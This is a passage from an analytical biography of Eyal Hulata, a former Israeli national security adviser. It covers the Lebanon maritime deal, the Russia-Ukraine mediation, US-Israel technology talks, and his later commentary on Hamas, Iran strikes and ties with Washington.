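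Hulata's admission may help explain why this argument has lasted. In November 2026, fact-checkers at the Israeli business daily Globes rechecked the maps and court rulings and again rejected the claim that the government had handed sovereign territory to Hezbollah.

Even Bennett, who had appointed Hulata, was lukewarm about the agreement. He thought it necessary in the circumstances but called it neither a historic victory nor a terrible surrender.

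#### What became of it

The head of the army, Aviv Kochavi, told ministers that the agreement improved Israel's security. Some researchers in Military Intelligence and the Mossad disagreed and expected any quiet to be temporary, according to JNS's *Israeli defense establishment divided on Lebanon maritime border deal*. The quiet ended in October 2023, a year after the signing, when Hezbollah began firing at Israel. That fighting grew out of the Gaza war rather than a dispute over gas, so it is little evidence of whether the agreement prevented an earlier clash over Karish.

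On the eve of the election, Netanyahu promised to "neutralize" the agreement, as he said he had done with the Oslo Accords with the Palestinians, according to The Maritime Executive's *Netanyahu Pledges to "Neutralize" Israel-Lebanon Maritime Border Deal*. He won, but more than three years later, in March 2026, his energy minister, Eli Cohen, called the agreement "a surrender document" and said the government was still reviewing whether to cancel it, according to Al-Modon's *Israeli Minister Calls Lebanon Maritime Deal a Surrender* (2026).

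### Mediating between Russia and Ukraine

On the second day of Russia's invasion in February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Bennett to mediate with Vladimir Putin. Bennett was one of the few leaders who could still talk to both men. Israel had maintained relations with Russia largely because Russian forces were in Syria, where Israel had security interests. Hulata gave his account of the mediation a year later in Axios' *Inside Israel's failed Ukraine-Russia mediation efforts* (2023).

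The idea of going to Moscow came out of the German chancellor Olaf Scholz's visit to Jerusalem on 2 March. Hulata said that Israel wanted a clear mandate from the United States, France, Germany and Britain before Bennett went, but it did not get one. Bennett recalled that France was in favour, Britain was unenthusiastic and the Americans were sceptical. Sullivan doubted that Putin was ready to stop, but told Bennett to go and hear what he had to say.

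Bennett met Putin on 5 March and came away thinking a deal was possible. Hulata said that for the next month mediation was "almost the only thing we did". Russian and Ukrainian diplomats were negotiating in Belarus, and the Ukrainians sent their drafts to Jerusalem for comment. Hulata and two other people involved told Axios that the sides exchanged about 18 drafts.

Some Ukrainians objected to Bennett's part in this. A senior official in Kyiv said that on 8 March Bennett had told Zelensky to accept Putin's proposal, according to Axios' *Ukrainian official* (2022). The official also wanted Bennett to offer proposals of his own. Israel and Zelensky's adviser Mykhailo Podolyak both denied the story, and Podolyak said that Israel was urging Russia to be more realistic. The Algemeiner's *Ukraine Trusts in Israeli Mediation, Denies Bennett Advised Caving to Russia* (2022) quotes an Israeli official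 as saying that Putin had offered no such deal. Podolyak's denial is some evidence against the story because it came from the side supposedly under pressure, but he also had a reason to keep the mediator friendly. By 23 March, officials in Kyiv were losing patience, according to The Intercept (2022).

Hulata said that the effort was already failing by late March and "finally died" when Russian troops left Bucha and the world learned of the atrocities against civilians there. He said it failed because each side thought it was winning and Western governments saw a chance to strengthen NATO while the war weakened Russia. He also concluded that the real issues were "unbridgeable". If so, the optimism after the Moscow meeting was a misjudgement, and Sullivan had read Putin better than the Israelis.

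*Israel no longer trying to mediate between Russia and Ukraine* (Morag, 2022) reports that an official travelling with Lapid confirmed in July that Israel was no longer mediating. "It's true, we failed, but I was proud we tried," Hulata told Axios.

### The Technology Dialogue

During the July 2022 visit, Biden and Lapid also launched the U.S.-Israel Strategic High-Level Dialogue on Technology, led by the two countries' national security councils. The White House announced yearly meetings, the first in Israel that autumn. That meeting took place in Washington instead, on 28 September, and Hulata and Sullivan chaired it.

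Israel wanted access to the big American laboratories working on quantum computing and AI, where its scientists had no foothold, according to Al-Monitor. Axios' *U.S. and Israel launch high-level tech talks, with an eye on China* explains that the Americans were worried sensitive technology might reach China through Israel. Chinese firms were investing in Israeli technology companies, and Chinese partners were involved in research at Israeli universities. The Trump administration had already raised this with Netanyahu, who wanted closer economic ties with China and resisted any significant steps. The new government was more willing to treat Chinese investment as a security matter.

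The dialogue also covered climate technology, pandemics and quantum science. On AI, according to the White House, the two governments said they intended to:

- support research that would bring trustworthy AI into healthcare, including the treatment of veterans, and share the results
- share their approaches to managing the risks of AI, and advance international standards that both support
- share lessons from pilots of trustworthy AI, and look for secure ways to share data
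- support research that uses AI to breed crops better able to withstand climate change

These promises are modest, with no budgets or deadlines, and narrower than the July plans, which had included AI for transport and technologies for protecting privacy.

The part about China was called "trusted technology ecosystems". The governments agreed on a work plan covering research security (keeping sensitive research out of the wrong hands), export controls and the screening of foreign investment, but the White House did not publish the details. Hulata told reporters that Israel shared the American concerns and wanted to prevent "abuse of technology by bad actors", without naming China. But a senior Israeli official had said before the meeting that Israel did not want restrictions that would significantly hamper its technology companies.

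The two governments planned to review their progress in Israel in 2023. By then Hulata had left office.

### Leaving office

Netanyahu won the election of 1 November 2022. Later that month, according to The Jewish Press, the broadcaster KAN reported that Hulata had told Lapid he would resign once the new government took office. KAN named Ron Dermer, a former ambassador to Washington, and Eyal Zamir, a former deputy head of the army, as possible successors.

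Netanyahu chose neither. Hulata served under him for about ten days, from 29 December, when the new government took office, until Tzachi Hanegbi replaced him on 8 January 2023. Dermer became minister of strategic affairs instead. In July 2024 he and Hanegbi went to Washington for a meeting of the consultative group that Hulata had once led, according to the White House's *Readout of U.S.-Israel Strategic Consultative Group* (2024). Hulata said on the FDD podcast in 2025 that he had left office in June 2023, but he joined FDD that month and probably mixed up the two dates.

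## What has he done and argued since leaving office?

Since January 2023, Hulata has worked for think tanks and companies and has often commented on Israeli security, especially Iran. He does not appear to have returned to government or entered politics. In July 2026, Israeli news sites still introduced him simply as a former head of the NSC.

### FDD and his other posts

FDD announced Hulata's fellowship, the first in its International Fellows Program, on 22 June 2023. His subjects were Iran, Middle East security and the normalisation of Israel's relations with Muslim countries. He spent two years in Washington, moved back to Israel in the summer of 2025 and kept his fellowship. His articles for FDD include *What Will the U.S. Do to Stop a Nuclear Iran?* and a piece with Natalie Ecanow on attacks by Iranian-backed groups in Azerbaijan and Pakistan. FDD lists both under 2024.

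FDD calls itself a nonpartisan research institute and says it takes no money from foreign governments. Its critics, many of them supporters of the 2015 nuclear agreement, see it as a hawkish advocacy group that pushes the United States towards confrontation with Iran and stays close to the Israeli right. Both descriptions can be true, because FDD works with both American parties but takes sides on policy. A Democratic congressman spoke at one of the events described below. FDD's chief executive, Mark Dubowitz, said in 2025 that its view "as an institution" was that Iran must give up enriching uranium altogether. Hulata made many of his arguments at FDD's own events and on its podcasts, where the hosts mostly agreed with him.

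His other known posts are:

- chairman of the board of Hellman-Aldubi, an Israeli company, from March 2023
- member of the advisory council of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank
- member of an advisory council on technology diplomacy
- adviser to start-ups in advanced energy and sustainability

Only the first has a public starting date. Reichman University's biography mentions the London post, and ICDS mentions the start-ups without naming them. The start-ups suggest that he kept up the interest in climate technology he began pursuing in 2021.

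### Hamas and 7 October

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, nine months after Hulata left office. On 16 October, at the FDD event *Terror, Sunsets, and Declining Pressure*, he discussed the failure and admitted that he had shared the assumption behind it.

Israeli officials had believed that Hamas would avoid a war because it now governed more than two million people and had something to lose. They thought they could give it incentives to look after those people. "Well, we were wrong," Hulata said. He said Hamas preferred killing Jews to taking care of its own population. This is probably the closest thing to a public account of what the NSC assumed about Gaza while he ran it.

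Hulata said he had not shared a second assumption, that the 2021 war in Gaza had deterred Hamas. Army officers told him this when he was national security adviser. He doubted it because Hamas knew that Israel could hurt it but would rather be doing other things.

The two statements are somewhat hard to reconcile. If Hamas did not fear Israel, Israel was relying on incentives alone and had reason to guard the border more heavily. Hulata gave this account after the attack, and it is unclear how hard he pressed his doubts while in office.

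Hulata said Israel had left Hamas alone because it had to concentrate on Iran, which he ranked first, second and third among its problems. In August 2022 Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, for three days. Hamas stayed out, and that same month Hulata was in Washington arguing about the nuclear agreement. A longer war in Gaza would have taken attention away from Iran. He warned that Israel would lose overall if it now went from one Iranian-backed group to the next while Iran moved closer to a bomb. He supported the Bennett government's "Octopus Doctrine" of acting against Iran itself, often covertly, rather than only against the groups it arms.

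But this ranking may have helped to leave Israel exposed. Hamas, the enemy Israel had decided to keep quiet, carried out the deadliest attack in the country's history without a nuclear weapon. Hulata could answer that Iran was behind Hamas, and Iran had certainly supplied it with money, training and equipment. It is less clear whether Iran helped to plan the attack. Hulata said he did not need to wait for a "smoking gun", since intelligence that good would have warned Israel in advance. That explains why proof might be missing, but it is not evidence of Iranian planning. The night before Hulata spoke, Biden had said there was no evidence of direct Iranian involvement.

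#### What should follow in Gaza

Hulata supported the government's aim of ending Hamas's rule, which he said would take diplomacy with Egypt and Saudi Arabia as well as force. Two weeks later he said that Israel had less time to fight than it thought and that humanitarian aid for Gaza was in Israel's interest, according to Jewish Insider's *Israel doesn’t have the time it thinks it has* (2023). The two points are probably connected, since he had said at the FDD event that Iran was waiting for Western opinion to turn against Israel, and hunger in Gaza would speed that up.

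It was unclear who would govern Gaza instead. In November 2023 Hulata said that Israel would not control the territory and that the Palestinian Authority, which runs parts of the West Bank, was incapable of doing so.

By May 2025 Hulata was saying that Israel had done more damage to Hamas than to any other enemy it had fought, but that defeating Hamas would not end extremism in Gaza (Young, *Israel not prioritizing Iran, beating Hamas won’t end Gaza extremism*). The following month he discussed what the hosts of a Middle East Institute (2025) podcast called Gaza's "dire humanitarian situation". After a later ceasefire brought home nearly all the living hostages, he credited Trump and his envoys but said the questions of disarming Hamas and securing Gaza politically were still open. He had been right that military success would not settle those questions, though he had not offered a successor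 to Hamas.

### What a deal with Iran would need

In the spring of 2025, while Trump was seeking a new nuclear deal, Dubowitz asked Hulata on FDD's podcast what Israel could accept. Hulata answered that the deal would have to improve substantially on the main faults of the 2015 agreement, or it would be just as bad.

He thought the agreement's worst fault was that it let Iran enrich uranium at all. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. He also faulted the agreement for neglecting missiles, armed groups and work on the weapon itself, gaps that Biden had hoped to close in a second agreement.

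He also rejected the end dates on the agreement's limits, saying he could not understand why anyone had expected Iran to be trustworthy by 2031. He called Iran's government revolutionary and thought any deal with a time limit would be dangerous, so Iran should dismantle its enrichment plants for good. This is a harsh judgement of an agreement he had reportedly not wanted to fight in 2015, but he may have disliked its terms then too.

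Iran has refused for more than twenty years to give up enrichment, so a government that insists it do so may get no deal, and thus no limits or inspections. Hulata's position makes sense only if Israel or the United States has a better way to stop Iran, which in practice means force.

### Deterrence and the strikes of 2024

Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time on the night of 13 April 2024, with drones and missiles. Israel, the United States and others shot down nearly all of them, and Biden told Netanyahu to "take the win". Hulata disagreed, telling the podcast that the attack had failed because the defence was good, and that "you cannot deter by defending". Israel answered with a small, precise strike on an air-defence site. Hulata thought the strike was clever but not painful, and Iran attacked again in October.

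Scholars of deterrence would not accept the general rule. They distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens pain, from deterrence by denial, which convinces an enemy that an attack will fail. In this case, though, the evidence favours Hulata. By his account, Iran responded to the failure in April by leaving out the drones that were easy to shoot down and firing ballistic missiles instead. The defence changed Iran's methods but did not deter a second attack. It is harder to show that a more painful Israeli response in April would have prevented it.

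Biden wanted a limited response to the October attack. Hulata dismissed the American fear of a regional war as "more of an excuse", since Israel was already fighting on seven fronts and had badly weakened Hezbollah. But he praised Netanyahu for not attacking Iran's nuclear sites. He argued that Israel should attack them only if it was confident that Iran could not then rush to build a bomb with whatever was left. He assumed that Israeli officials had not been confident enough.

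### The war of June 2025

Israel attacked the nuclear sites eight months later, on 13 June 2025. Hulata discussed the ongoing war in FDD's *The Israel-Iran War is Here. Now What?* (2025). Dubowitz introduced him there as a former head of the Mossad's "Iran division", a post his official biographies do not mention.

By Hulata's own test, the attack was a gamble. Iran still had its stockpile of enriched uranium, which is hard to destroy with bombs, and its enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies under a mountain beyond the reach of Israeli weapons. But he argued that Israel had hit a different part of the process by killing at least nine of the leading experts who could turn enriched uranium into a warhead. He said even weapons-grade uranium "is not going to blow up anywhere" without them and their laboratories.

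Before the war, Israeli and American intelligence broadly agreed that Iran would need a year or two to build a warhead that fitted on a missile. Hulata thought it might now need two or three years, perhaps more. He also hoped that Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would no longer trust his scientists to build one.

As for the timing, Hulata cited Israeli intelligence, which Netanyahu had described in public, that Khamenei had approved the first steps towards a nuclear weapon. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Both claims could be right if Khamenei gave his approval after that, but Israel has not published enough for outsiders to check.

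Hulata said the problem would be solved permanently only if the Islamic Republic ended or Iran gave up its whole programme under inspection, as Libya had done. He described everything else, including the strikes, as "buying time."

Supporters of the 2015 agreement can point out that Hulata rejected it because its limits would run out after ten or fifteen years, but defended a war that he estimated had gained a year or two. He would probably reply that the deal made Iran richer while it waited and that the war left it weaker. That is a real advantage, but unlike the deal, the war also left other governments knowing less about what Iran is doing with the uranium, because Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors within weeks.

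#### Regime change

Hulata considered the end of the Islamic Republic one of two permanent solutions, but he did not want Israel to make it a war aim. He recalled 1982, when Israel invaded Lebanon and tried to install Bachir Gemayel as its president. He said the result still scarred Israelis, and that Americans had similar memories of Iraq and Libya. He argued that Iranians should choose their own government, but that Israel could support them and that strikes that made the regime look weak might help.

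Helping regime change is hard to distinguish in practice from aiming for it, especially when the targets include state television and the security officials who suppress protests. Bombing can also rally people behind a government they dislike. Hulata recognised part of this problem when he said that Israel Katz, the defence minister, had made a mistake by appearing to threaten the people of Tehran.

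His main worry was that the war had no defined end. With control of the skies over Tehran, he argued, Israel could always find one more target and be "dragged in an endless conflict". He said that if he were still national security adviser, he would try to make the government decide what counted as enough. The war lasted twelve days. American bombers struck Fordow four days after the episode appeared, and Trump announced a ceasefire soon after.

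Hulata later called the Iranian nuclear threat "far from resolved" (i24NEWS, *Iran nuclear threat 'far from resolved', says Former National Security Chief*) and said the time to contain it was running out. In July 2026 he warned that Iran might break out to a bomb, according to the Israeli news site Srugim. If he is right, the war gained some time, as he had said, but not very much.

### Israel's strategy and its tie to Washington

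In May 2025 Hulata argued that the government had no "clear security doctrine", that it was not giving priority to Iran, and that it should not miss chances for normalisation with Arab states. His criticism on Iran soon looked wrong, because Israel attacked Iran seventeen days after the article appeared and must have been preparing for months. His criticism on doctrine was sounder, and he made a more specific version of it in June, when he feared that Israel had not decided when to stop fighting.

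He has worried for longer about American support. At an event in Washington on the first anniversary of the Hamas attack, he said Israel's security was suffering because it had become a partisan issue in the United States. Jewish Insider's *At AEI event, Hulata cautions Israel not to squander goodwill from Democrats* (2024) also reports that he advised Israel to consider the long-term damage to the relationship before any major attack on Iran without American support.

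This is hard to reconcile with his view that the Jerusalem Declaration left Israel free to attack Iran. His remarks in June 2025 suggest he thinks Israel would rarely use that freedom. He said that Netanyahu had held off in April 2025 because Trump objected, and that Israel would not have attacked in June if Trump had not wanted it to. He also said that American officials might talk about shades of green, but for Israelis the light was either red or green.

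Netanyahu's view that removing an existential threat is worth a quarrel with Washington is especially strong against Hulata, who also calls a nuclear Iran an existential threat. Hulata's best answer is that Israel would be less able to remove the threat if it lost American support. Only the United States had a bomb that could reach Fordow, and American forces helped to shoot down the missiles Iran fired in return.

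By the summer of 2026, Hulata thought Israel's relationship with the United States was in trouble. In a radio interview that Walla reported on 9 July, during a new escalation between Iran and the United States, he said the American administration openly distrusted the Israeli government, and Netanyahu in particular, and called this very disturbing. He had praised Netanyahu's handling of Iran the year before, so his service under Netanyahu's rivals does not fully explain the criticism. A week later, according to Srugim, he criticised the coalition's rush to pass laws as a "clearance sale".

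### Technology

Hulata's clearest public statement on technology is a short one he wrote for the advisory council on technology diplomacy. He argued that liberal democracies' innovative cultures had produced the world's most sophisticated platforms, but that their liberal values gave adversaries the means to "infiltrate our societies and crumble us from within". He wanted governments, institutions and companies to reduce this risk while keeping their technology industries vibrant.

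Few people would dispute that, because the statement leaves out the difficulty that most ways of keeping out foreign influence campaigns also restrict citizens or companies. The campaigns use the same open platforms as everyone else. Hulata acknowledged this tension but did not say which restrictions he would accept.

He seems to have said little in public about AI or cyber policy. In the June 2025 podcast, he did say of Israel's long campaign against the Iranian nuclear programme that "we used cyber capabilities and worms", but quickly added that the Mossad had never taken credit.
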